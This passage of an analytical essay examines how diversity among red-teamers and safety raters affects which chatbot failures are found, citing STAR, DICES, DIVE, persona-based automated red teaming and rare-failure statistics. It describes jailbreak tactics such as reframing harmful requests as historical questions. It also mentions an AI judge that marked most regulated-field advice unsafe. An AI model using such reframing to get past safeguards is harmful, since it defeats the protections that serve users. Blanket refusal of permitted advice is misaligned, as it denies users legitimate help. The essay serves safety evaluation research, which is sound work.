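Advocates of diverse teams often rely on a stronger claim. Lu Hong and Scott Page found in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team drawn at random from a varied population of problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individual problem solvers. Page said in a University of Michigan press release, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), that this happens because the best problem solvers tend to think alike and so add little to one another.

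Their "problem solvers" were small algorithms that searched for the highest value among 2,000 points arranged in a circle. Each solver is an ordered list of three different numbers between 1 and 20. It cycles through the numbers, checking the point that many steps ahead and moving there if the value is higher. It stops when none of the three numbers leads to a higher value. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, a team of ten chosen at random beat a team of the ten that did best alone.

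The mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) and got the same result. Her list of the ten best solvers makes the reason fairly clear. Three of them use the numbers 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, so they get stuck at the same points. Two others share 4, 12 and 13, so the ten solvers were in effect only seven different ones.

Thompson objects to the conclusion that diversity explains the random team's success. Hong and Page measured diversity by the number of positions in which two lists differ. Thompson built teams with the highest possible score on that measure, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She suggests that one could just as well claim that "randomness trumps diversity" on this evidence.

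Thompson is harsher about the theorem that accompanies the simulation. After she corrects an error in it, it roughly assumes that any solver working alone sometimes fails, that all of them together never fail, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. The theorem then compares two very large teams. One is random and almost certainly contains every kind of solver, so it always succeeds. The other consists of the best performers from an even larger pool, who are all copies of the single best solver, so it sometimes fails. She concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, and that applying it to hiring would require making copies of the applicants.

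A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and argues that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence about when, which seems about right.

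For testing chatbots, the assumption about copies is the most obviously wrong, because a second human tester with the same habits as the first still finds some things the first missed, as the two A's did above. The covariance formula is a better guide because it leaves open whether variety or skill matters more in a given case. Thompson's point about randomness may still have a practical use. A company that picks testers to be as unlike one another as possible could end up with a more unusual and less useful group than if it had chosen at random from its expected users.

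### Attackers who belong to the targeted group

An experiment at Google DeepMind tested whether people are better at attacking a chatbot on matters that concern their own group. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 conversations in which paid participants tried to make a proprietary chatbot break its developer's rules. For each conversation, software assembled instructions that named the rule to break, how aggressive to be and what sort of use to imitate, such as looking something up. Participants had to pick a topic in advance. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both.

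Weidinger and colleagues assigned half the attacks on each group to its members and the other half to outsiders. They expected members to know the stereotypes better and so to attack more realistically.

Insiders got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of their conversations, and outsiders did so in 29% (*p* = 0.30). Insiders got it to break at least one rule, assigned or not, in 41% of their conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders (*p* = 0.10). Neither difference is statistically significant, and they are in opposite directions.

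Group membership made a clearer difference among raters. In-group raters judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, and out-group raters in 39% (*p* = 0.01). Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* cites earlier work in which insiders rated conversations as more harmful, and treats it as evidence of expertise gained from experience. In STAR, that expertise showed in how people rated conversations but had no measurable effect on how they attacked the chatbot.

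Insiders and outsiders could succeed equally often as attackers while exposing different stereotypes, just as testers A and B in the two-fault example each succeed half the time but find different faults. Weidinger and colleagues compared the two groups' success rates, which correspond to the averages in the formula, but premise 2 depends on the covariance. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that the groups are interchangeable.

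The instructions may also have removed most of the insiders' advantage. An outsider who reads "target Asian women" doesn't have to come up with that group, which may be the step outsiders do worst. So the experiment is evidence against insiders being much better at carrying out an attack someone else has specified, but it didn't test whether they are better at deciding what to attack.

Specifying the attacks did uncover a disparity, but as with the face classifiers in *Gender Shades*, someone had to think of testing race and gender in combination. Weidinger and colleagues found that the chatbot was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about one race or one gender than another, but that it treated some groups of non-white women worse than the separate results for race and gender would have predicted.

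Matching people to groups meant that the chatbot faced fewer attacks concerning non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The designers gave instructions about a group only when they had enough members of it, and they could not recruit as many people from these three groups as they wanted. Although the pool was deliberately varied, everyone in it lived in the United States and attacked in English, and only 1% were known to be 65 or older.

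### Where the attacks went

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with those in two earlier collections, one from red teaming at Anthropic and one from a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. They included a fourth collection of real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot did something undesirable. Software grouped all the conversations by similarity into twenty clusters. The table gives the percentage of each collection that fell into six of them.

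| Theme | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 25.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Racism | 16.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Help with malicious acts | 1.0 | 21.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Passwords and account security | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 2.6 |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30.1 |
| Image analysis and software | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.5 |

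STAR's red teamers focused on the areas their instructions specified. The other two exercises gave people more freedom, but their attacks still clustered around malicious requests in one case and secrets such as passwords in the other. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that red teamers drift toward whatever is familiar or easy to exploit, and that rewards for quick results make this worse. Letting varied people attack however they like therefore doesn't guarantee varied attacks.

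The last two rows are the most worrying because together they account for nearly 44% of the conversations that users flagged but less than 1% of the red teamers' conversations. The question about insulin and *saa mbili* would presumably count as a request for advice, which red teamers rarely made.

Part of the mismatch has innocent explanations. Users can flag an answer because it is useless, STAR's participants could not upload files, and differences in style may affect where a conversation appears on the map. STAR also set out to study hate speech and stereotypes, so many conversations about them are to be expected. Still, Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three exercises fully overlapped with real users' complaints. I read the table as suggesting that a tester's role matters at least as much as their background, because someone trying to break a chatbot has different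 conversations from someone trying to get help from it.

### What insiders bring, and what it costs them

*Dark and Bright Side* reports a Korean study in which 20 students or graduates of universities outside Seoul each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about people like them. Many Koreans look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*, a derogatory term.

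The participants made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. They decided for themselves whether an attack had worked, so the 63% success rate isn't comparable with STAR's.

Participants did draw on their own experience in their prompts. One, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in certain neighbourhoods wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then phones a friend about the candidate. The chatbot added its own insults about the candidate's shabby looks and lack of confidence. Other participants wrote about blind dates, sneering relatives and new colleagues. Several said they pressed further whenever an answer felt uncomfortably like something people had said to them in real life.

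An outsider could have written some of these prompts after an afternoon of reading about Korean universities. The study included no outsiders, so we can't tell whether they would have. The researchers also gave every participant a set of attack templates, such as asking the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and most participants kept the templates open throughout. Some of their success was probably due to the templates.

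The psychological harm is better documented. Participants' distress and negative feelings each rose by about one standard deviation during the task. They became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted in ways that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and others said they felt ashamed or that their future might not turn out well.

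This happened despite precautions that a commercial test might skip. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, had someone trained in counselling watch for distress, and offered a guided meditation afterwards. Even a participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having tried so hard to get ChatGPT to call *jibangdae* students inferior.

Most participants were nonetheless glad to have taken part. Fourteen said the session was too short, and many spoke of protecting others from the same prejudice. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from attacking one's own identity and how much from reading offensive text for 45 minutes. It also had no follow-up, so the effects may have faded by the next day or lasted for months.

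Together with STAR, this suggests a way to divide the work. If outsiders with good instructions succeed about as often as insiders, a developer could give them much of the repetitive attacking, and ask insiders to suggest what to attack and to judge the answers. Insiders would still have to read unpleasant material, but they wouldn't have to spend hours writing insults against themselves. The plan would fail if insiders get their best ideas only in the middle of a conversation, as several of the Korean participants described.

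### Opening the test to the public

A developer can open testing to anyone who wants to take part instead of recruiting particular groups. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three such exercises from late 2024, all of which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run.

The first was the red teaming part of NIST's ARIA pilot, which enrolled 457 people. Any adult living in the United States could join the online qualifier, and the organisers encouraged lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers to apply. Besides tricking the meal planner, participants tried to make a travel assistant get facts wrong and a film and television assistant give away plots. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot as a whole, which also included tests without human participants and trials by ordinary users.

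The organisers then invited the 30 highest scorers to a second exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Over three days, two teams attacked office software from four developers, looking for six categories of risk from a NIST framework. They also had to assess whether the framework was useful to red teamers.

Picking the top 30 is the strategy that Hong and Page warned against. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that the resulting team nevertheless had a wide range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. This may have been possible because the first stage was open, whereas a company that ranks only its own engineers will select only engineers. Sending 30 random entrants from the qualifier to the conference as well could have shown which group found more and how much their findings overlapped.

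Singapore's challenge, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority organised, focused most directly on culture. Participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for bias in their own languages and settings, some in person and some online. The organisers wanted a method that other countries could reuse. They also used the data to start building benchmarks, so that once a person had found a local failure, software could check later models for it. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that human red teaming is slow and expensive.

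The three exercises show that a government can organise hundreds of strangers to attack a model. They are weaker evidence that the strangers' variety accounted for the failures they found. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes no parallel team of people similar to one another attacking the same systems, and hundreds of extra testers will find extra failures whether or not they vary. Volunteers also choose themselves, and people who sign up for a hacking contest about chatbots may have more in common with security engineers than with their neighbours.

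### Simulated people

Software can generate attacks far more cheaply than people can, and developers could try to make it imitate different people. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added invented characters to RainbowPlus, an automated red teaming program. RainbowPlus takes a harmful request from a list and has a language model rewrite it repeatedly, using combinations of risk category and attack style, such as deliberate misspelling. In the new version, the model also reads a description of a person and rewrites the request as that person might put it.

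Some of the characters were "experts", such as a political strategist or a historical revisionist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. In another variant, the program generated a new character whenever it judged that one would suit the request better. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers. Each condition produced 2,000 prompts. The diversity score in the table is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

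| Characters added to RainbowPlus | Successful attacks | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Experts invented as needed | 23% | 0.62 |
| Ordinary users invented as needed | 15% | 0.67 |

The experts helped a great deal and the ordinary users only a little. A rise from 11% to 13% is about 40 extra successes in 2,000 related prompts, which could easily be luck. When Deng and colleagues used only invented ordinary users, without RainbowPlus's own methods, the success rate fell to 8%.

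The two fixed experts succeeded by reusing the same approach. The historical revisionist, for instance, kept moving requests into the past ("In the 1920s, how can we...?"), which works on many subjects. Like tester A in the earlier example, the revisionist is very good at finding one kind of fault and likely to find it again. Inventing new experts as needed was slightly less successful but restored the variety.

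The ordinary characters probably didn't behave like ordinary people. Words typical of the stay-at-home mother's successful prompts included "homemade", "secretly" and "mom discreetly". In one prompt, "a concerned stay-at-home mom" wanted arguments for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. Real parents rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. Deng and colleagues describe some of the characters as fairly stereotypical and warn that the method isn't meant to reproduce what people with those identities would do.

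Every attack also began from HarmBench, the same public list of harmful requests that Gaikwad translated. The characters changed how a request sounded but not the underlying harm, so they could not fill the gaps that Gaikwad complains about. For example, a simulated Kenyan given a request about explosives would still ask about explosives. A program without this design's limit could start from harms peculiar to each country, which Choi and colleagues had a model find by searching the web.

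These success rates are hard to compare with the human ones, although the political strategist's 18% and the revisionist's 28% look similar to the 26 to 29% that STAR's red teamers achieved. The human attacks averaged about 16 turns against a different model and were judged by people, while each simulated attack was a single prompt to GPT-4o. The number of attacks is safer to compare. Deng and colleagues' nine conditions add up to about 18,000 prompts, more than twice the number of conversations that STAR collected from some 300 people, and a developer can rerun the program after every update.

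In the railway experiment, the runners missed slightly more faults than the readers, but it was still worth having one of each. This suggests that developers shouldn't choose between people and programs by asking which is better. If Gaikwad is right that people are better than programs at noticing harms missing from a list, a program and a Swahili speaker will find fewer of the same failures than two programs or two Swahili speakers would, so a developer who can afford only two testers should consider one of each.

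### What the same money would buy

None of the studies and exercises above compares a varied team with a uniform one on the same budget. That comparison would be the most useful one for a company deciding whom to recruit, because diverse testers usually cost more and the company could instead hire a larger uniform team for the same money.

As a rough calculation, suppose the chatbot company can afford either 100 hours of testing by its own staff, or 50 hours by staff and 25 by Swahili speakers, who cost twice as much to recruit and pay. Suppose also that a Swahili speaker has a 5% chance of running into the clock error each hour, and that the staff, who write only in English, have no chance. The all-staff test would always miss the error, while the mixed test would miss it 28% of the time.

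If the staff have translation software and a page of notes on local customs, they too have some chance of finding the error. If that chance is 1% per hour, the all-staff test misses the error 37% of the time and the mixed test 17%. At 3% per hour, the figures are 5% and 6%, so paying more for Swahili speakers brings no benefit. The break-even point for this error is about 2.5% per hour, where staff are half as effective per hour as the Swahili speakers, who cost twice as much.

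The calculation treats every hour as an independent attempt. But people repeat themselves, so by the variance formula the hundredth hour of staff time would be worth less than the first, which favours the mixed team. On the other hand, the notes have to mention Swahili hours, and someone has to know enough to include them.

A proper experiment would give a varied team and a uniform team the same money, system and instructions, and have raters from the affected groups judge the results without knowing which team produced them. It should count distinct failures, treating ten versions of one stereotype as a single discovery, and report how many each team found that the other missed. It would also need a third team that runs automated attacks on the same budget. If the uniform team and the automated attacks together found nearly everything the varied team did, premise 2 would be true but would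 matter little in practice, because there would be cheaper ways to get the same inputs.

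## Who decides that an output is harmful

A tester can trigger a failure that never appears in the results. Premise 3 is that someone recognises the failure, and that their judgement is not lost when the developer combines it with other people's. STAR found a modest gap between in-group and out-group raters. Two larger Google projects, one on chatbot conversations and one on generated images, show in more detail how raters differ.

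### A hundred raters for one conversation

Most developers have three to five people rate each output. That is too few to tell whether a lone dissenter made a mistake or belongs to a group that sees the matter differently. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar matters, and a single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe. Another 990 conversations each received 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

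In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. A panel of five, the usual size, would reach a majority for "unsafe" about 25% of the time if its members judged like the White raters and 83% of the time if they judged like the Black raters. A panel drawn from the whole pool would do so 66% of the time, so even a varied panel would pass this conversation about a third of the time.

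Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, so it may not be typical. To find the general pattern, they fitted a multilevel model to 101,286 ratings by 252 people. The model estimates how much ratings differ by traits such as race, gender and age, after allowing for differences between conversations and in how strict each rater is. The odds of giving a harsher rating were about 3.1 times as high for South Asian raters as for White raters (95% credible interval 2.2 to 4.4), and about half as high for East Asian raters as for White raters. Women's odds were 1.25 times men's, but the interval just included 1, which would mean no difference. Younger raters were stricter than older ones.

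For Black raters, the odds ratio was 1.14 overall, with an interval that included 1, but about 4 in the lynching-tree conversation. The two figures are compatible because this version of the model uses a single shift per group for all conversations, which averages strong reactions to a few conversations with ordinary reactions to the rest. A developer who checks only whether a group is stricter overall can miss the outputs that the group minds most.

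### How much a trait explains

Individuals differ far more than groups do. In Homan and colleagues' model without traits, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.3 times the average rater's odds of giving a harsher rating. Adding traits and combinations of traits lowered that figure only to about 2.2. The model's fixed effects account for 28 to 30% of the variation, but that isn't the share due to traits, because those effects also include which batch a conversation came from.

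Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured more directly how much of the disagreement about the same text any one trait could explain, using DICES and two other collections of ratings. No trait explained more than 1.7% of the disagreement in DICES, or more than 6.2% in any of the three. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

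Gaps between groups can still matter when the percentages are this small. If 30% of one group and 40% of an equally large group call a reply unsafe, group membership explains only about 1% of the variation (0.05² ÷ (0.35 × 0.65)), because people within each group disagree so much. Even for the lynching-tree conversation, race explains only about 11% of the variation among the Black and White raters. A developer can therefore learn something about a group's average from a trait that barely helps predict what one person will say.

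Wang and colleagues write a rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = baseline for the text + shift for the rater's group + individual remainder

Averaging the ratings of *n* people from a group divides the variance from individual differences by *n* but leaves the group's shared tendency unchanged. If 40% of a group would call a reply unsafe, an estimate from ten members has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and one from 100 members about 5. A developer therefore learns little about Swahili speakers in general by including one in a panel of five, though that person may still recognise something the other four don't.

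### Thirty groups and a thousand images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image. Its 637 raters fall into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the pair and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

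The probability that a randomly chosen woman gives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man is about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It is 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White one, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations, a tiny but statistically significant difference. An earlier report on the study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), gives mean scores out of 4 of 1.08 for women and 0.85 for men, and 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters. The gap between Black and White raters roughly halved, to 1.35 against 1.15, when they judged how harmful others would find the image. Some White raters evidently expected other people to object to images that didn't bother them. Agreement among all raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and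 0 is the level expected by chance.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated what a panel would miss without a given group. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group usually flagged and the others usually passed. For Black, Latino and South Asian raters, the count was 24 to 28 images each out of the 450 in the bias category, or about 6%.

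That bears directly on premise 3, but the figure may be too high. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so a hundred draws of five mostly repeat the same people. Six raters chosen without regard to ethnicity would also disagree with everyone else about some images by chance, and diversity adds only the disagreement above that baseline.

Trained specialists are the usual alternative to a varied crowd, but the two projects got opposite results when they compared the groups. In DICES, an expert's label differed from the crowd's majority vote for 34% of conversations. Only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30% of all cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. In DIVE, 25% of the images were safe according to most of the experts but unsafe according to the varied raters, and they disagreed most about bias. The results differ partly because, in DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues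 favoured images that had already split the experts and counted the higher of each varied rater's two scores. Still, a developer who relied on only experts or only a crowd would have missed many outputs that the other group considered unsafe in one of the projects.

### Four verdicts on one slur

Suppose 100 raters, in ten groups of ten, judge a reply that contains a slur. All ten members of one group recognise the slur and score the reply 4 out of 4 for harm. The other 90 raters see an ordinary word and score the reply 0. They all also judge a harmless reply. Each rater has a 20% chance of mistakenly scoring it 4 and otherwise scores it 0.

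| Rule | Reply with the slur | Harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Passes, with 10% against | Passes, with about 20% against |
| Mean score, with a limit of 2 | Passes, at 0.4 | Passes, at about 0.8 |
| Results by group | 100% against in one group, 0% in nine | About 20% against in each group, with wide random variation |
| Any group can raise a flag | Stopped | Stopped 28% of the time |

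The harmless reply has a worse mean score than the slur, so any cutoff on the mean that blocks the slur also blocks the harmless reply. The same is true of any cutoff on the share of votes. Reporting results by group shows the difference, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

Under the last rule, a group flags a reply if at least half its members call it unsafe. A group of ten people flags the harmless reply with probability 0.033, so at least one of ten such groups flags it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰, or about 28%. The developer would have to deal with about 280 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless replies.

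Splitting the raters into smaller groups raises the false alarm rate further. With twenty groups of five, where three votes in any group are enough for a flag, the rate is 70%. DIVE has about one rating per image from each of its 30 groups. If any one of 30 people could flag a reply, almost every harmless reply would be flagged.

Requiring eight votes out of ten would nearly eliminate the false alarms and still catch this slur if the group were unanimous, but real groups seldom are. If each member has only a 60% chance of recognising the slur, requiring half the votes catches it 83% of the time, while requiring eight catches it 17% of the time. With 50 members in each group, requiring half the votes would catch it 94% of the time with practically no false alarms, but each reply would need 500 ratings.

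A method that needs fewer ratings is to start with ten raters from each group and ask 40 more members of any group that flags a reply. For 1,000 harmless replies, that takes about 100,000 initial ratings and 13,000 more, instead of 500,000 in total. It would still catch the slur about 77% of the time and raise almost no false alarms. These figures assume that raters make mistakes independently. If a whole group misreads the same phrase, asking more of its members won't help.

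### Whether affected groups should count for more

Aroyo and colleagues avoid calling differences between raters "bias", because a chatbot's users will differ in the same ways and those differences may affect how well it works for them. On this view, averaging the ratings discards the useful information in raters' disagreements. In the slur example, the 90 people who saw nothing wrong provide no evidence that the word is harmless, so there is little reason to let them outvote the ten who know what it means. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters broadly and recording their traits. If money is short, they would rather reduce the number of conversations each rater judges than the number of raters for each conversation.

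One objection is that demographic traits are a poor stand-in for people's experiences. Aroyo and colleagues themselves describe traits as proxies for experiences that are hard to measure. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that written descriptions of raters' values carried more information about their ratings than demographic traits did. Grouping people by values also explained more of the variation than grouping them by the most predictive traits. The platform a company uses to hire raters can also matter. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Homan and Taylor, 2022) found significant differences between annotation platforms as well as between regions.

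Groups also disagree internally. About 30% of the Black raters did not call the lynching-tree conversation unsafe. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.4 for the youngest Black raters, who seem to share a distinctive view. It was 0.83 for the oldest Latino and East Asian raters, which would mean they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Neither figure was statistically significant. If such a group had a veto, in practice it would belong to the few members who happened to be on the panel.

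A developer releases one chatbot, or a few versions of it, so if it blocks everything that any group objects to, it will also block conversations about religion, sex and politics that other users want. Some objections will also be errors. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from carelessness and badly designed questions.

Much of this dispute depends on why raters disagree. If 90 raters don't know that a word is a slur, one who does can explain it, and the others can look it up and vote again. This doesn't require giving any group's votes extra weight, as long as each group can give its reasons before anyone counts the votes. People outside the affected group can also raise objections. In the DIVE study, one White woman objected that an image stereotyped Argentinians as poor.

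Explanation won't settle a disagreement about values. People may understand a joke about a prophet and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it. The developer then has to choose a standard, and it can use the ratings by group to see whom its choice will offend, but not to determine which standard is right.

### Language models as substitute raters

If a model could predict how each group would judge an output, a developer could skip most of the recruiting. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the best case for this approach. They asked models and people what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the judgements of at least 50 members of that group. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgements. People who estimated for the other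 gender were especially inaccurate.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a few yes-or-no answers give only a very rough estimate of a percentage. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the average from four women will typically be off by about 24 percentage points. A model can match that accuracy and still be badly wrong about many comments. But the comparison is fair to current practice, since developers often use only three to five raters.

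Models do worse when told to answer as a member of a group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the ratings of 23 downloadable models with human ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. With no group specified, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. Telling chat-trained models to answer as a Black person made their offensiveness ratings less like those of Black raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the average for all raters, while the instruction raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' scores by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that these groups take offence more easily.

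The same instruction helped base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Larger chat-trained models matched human ratings better overall, but across all the models, size barely correlated with how much the instruction helped. A bigger model alone may therefore not solve the problem, though Occhipinti and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

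More detailed descriptions don't reliably help either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available traits with five small models on five tasks. Where traits helped, one to three usually worked best, and the full profile was worse. They picked the best combinations after testing them all, so some of the gains are probably luck. In DIVE, adding traits raised a small model's correlation with human ratings from almost zero (0.02) to 0.23.

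It is also unclear whether models should reason before they answer. Wang and colleagues got better estimates of group averages when models first considered how a text might strike someone with the rater's traits. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning could make estimates worse, because models shifted from predicting what people would say to applying a rule of their own. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers were worse at reproducing human disagreement, while prompting ordinary chat models to think step by step helped. Training on checkable problems rewards finding the one right answer, which may be the wrong approach when people legitimately differ.

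Replacing a varied panel with one model also makes the verdict depend on the choice of model. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku that rated most answers in one category unsafe, on the ground that a model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. Other models judged the same answers less harshly. The information given to the judge matters too. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), model judges scored health advice 5 out of 7 for safety when given no information about the user, and 4 out of 7 when told that the user was moderately vulnerable. Human raters may well need the same information, since sharing a user's age or ethnicity doesn't tell them that the user has diabetes.

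Recognising the slur is easier for a model than predicting a group's average, and a model trained on text from many communities may do it better than 90 raters who have never heard the word. Choi and colleagues found that models notice a cultural mistake far more often when asked about it directly, which suggests asking the model whether any group would take the reply as an insult, and which one. A developer could then send the reply to people from that group. The developer would still need some human raters for replies that the model passed, especially in languages and communities with little written text. Amin and colleagues would also keep human raters for small or intersectional groups, and for decisions that will seem legitimate only if the people affected had a say.

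## How many trials it takes to see a rare failure

Premise 4 is that the failure is common enough to appear in the developer's trials. A developer that knows how many conversations it tested, and with whom, can use mostly arithmetic to work out which failures it has probably missed.

### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Suppose that a failure occurs with probability *p* in each test conversation, and that what happens in one conversation has no bearing on the others. A single conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* conversations all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test therefore reveals the failure at least once with probability

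1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure has a small probability *p* of occurring in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent test conversations is about 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ. This chance depends on *np*, the expected number of failures. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations will contain one on average, but 37% of the time they will contain none. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the developer needs about 3,000 conversations, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

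| Failure rate | Conversations for a 50% chance of seeing it | Conversations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,000 | 3,000,000 |

At five minutes each, three million conversations would keep 125 people busy full-time for a year.

The *p* in the formula is the failure rate in the testers' conversations, which can be very different from the rate among users. A tester who has heard about *saa mbili* can trigger the clock error on the first try. A small red team can therefore find failures that users would almost never meet by accident, but its success rate is a poor guide to how often users will run into them.

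### What a clean test rules out

If a test finds no failures, the true rate could still be above zero. A cautious developer can ask how high the rate could be without making a clean result very surprising. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, answer this for small drug trials. They set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α, the chance of error that the researcher will tolerate, and solve for *p*:

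upper bound = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With α = 0.05 this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. Carter and Woolson's example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with an experimental protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the treatment brings the rate below 31%, but the true rate could still be as high as 28%.

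If each of the 457 people in NIST's ARIA red teaming exercise had held 50 conversations (an assumed number) without a failure, those 22,850 conversations would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 7,600. An application that handles a million conversations daily could still fail about 130 times a day.

For a subgroup, the bound is much weaker. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works within age and gender groups. If 2% of the 457 testers spoke Swahili, those nine people would have 450 conversations in total, and seeing no failures in them would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 150 for Swahili speakers.

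This assumes that raters notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before concluding anything from a count of zero. If raters recognise only a quarter of the failures, the 22,850 conversations count as only about 5,700, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,900. A quarter is not an extreme assumption, since Singhania and colleagues found that one automated judge reported only a fifth to a quarter as many successful attacks as another.

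### Fifty conversations with the same person

Conversations with the same person are rarely independent. Someone who always writes times in the 24-hour format will avoid the clock error in all 50 conversations.

Two failures could each occur in one conversation in 5,000 overall but be spread differently across users. The first can happen to any user in any conversation. The second affects only one person in 1,000, who encounters it in a fifth of their conversations. The 457 testers, with 50 conversations each, would have a 99% chance of finding the first failure. They could find the second only if at least one of them was an affected person, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁷, or 37%.

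Survey statisticians express this loss as a smaller *effective sample size*. If each person contributes *m* conversations, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same person, then *n* conversations are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the concentrated failure ρ is about 0.2, so the 22,850 conversations are worth about 2,100. A clean test would rule out only rates above 1 in 700, instead of 1 in 7,600. If ρ were 1, each person's 50 conversations would be worth exactly one.

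A test in which 22,850 people each held one conversation would find either failure 99% of the time. For failures like these, a developer that can only afford a fixed number of conversations should spread them over as many people as possible, though recruiting each extra person costs money. Automated tests have the same problem when they reuse prompts, as Gaikwad's did.

### When the mix of testers matters

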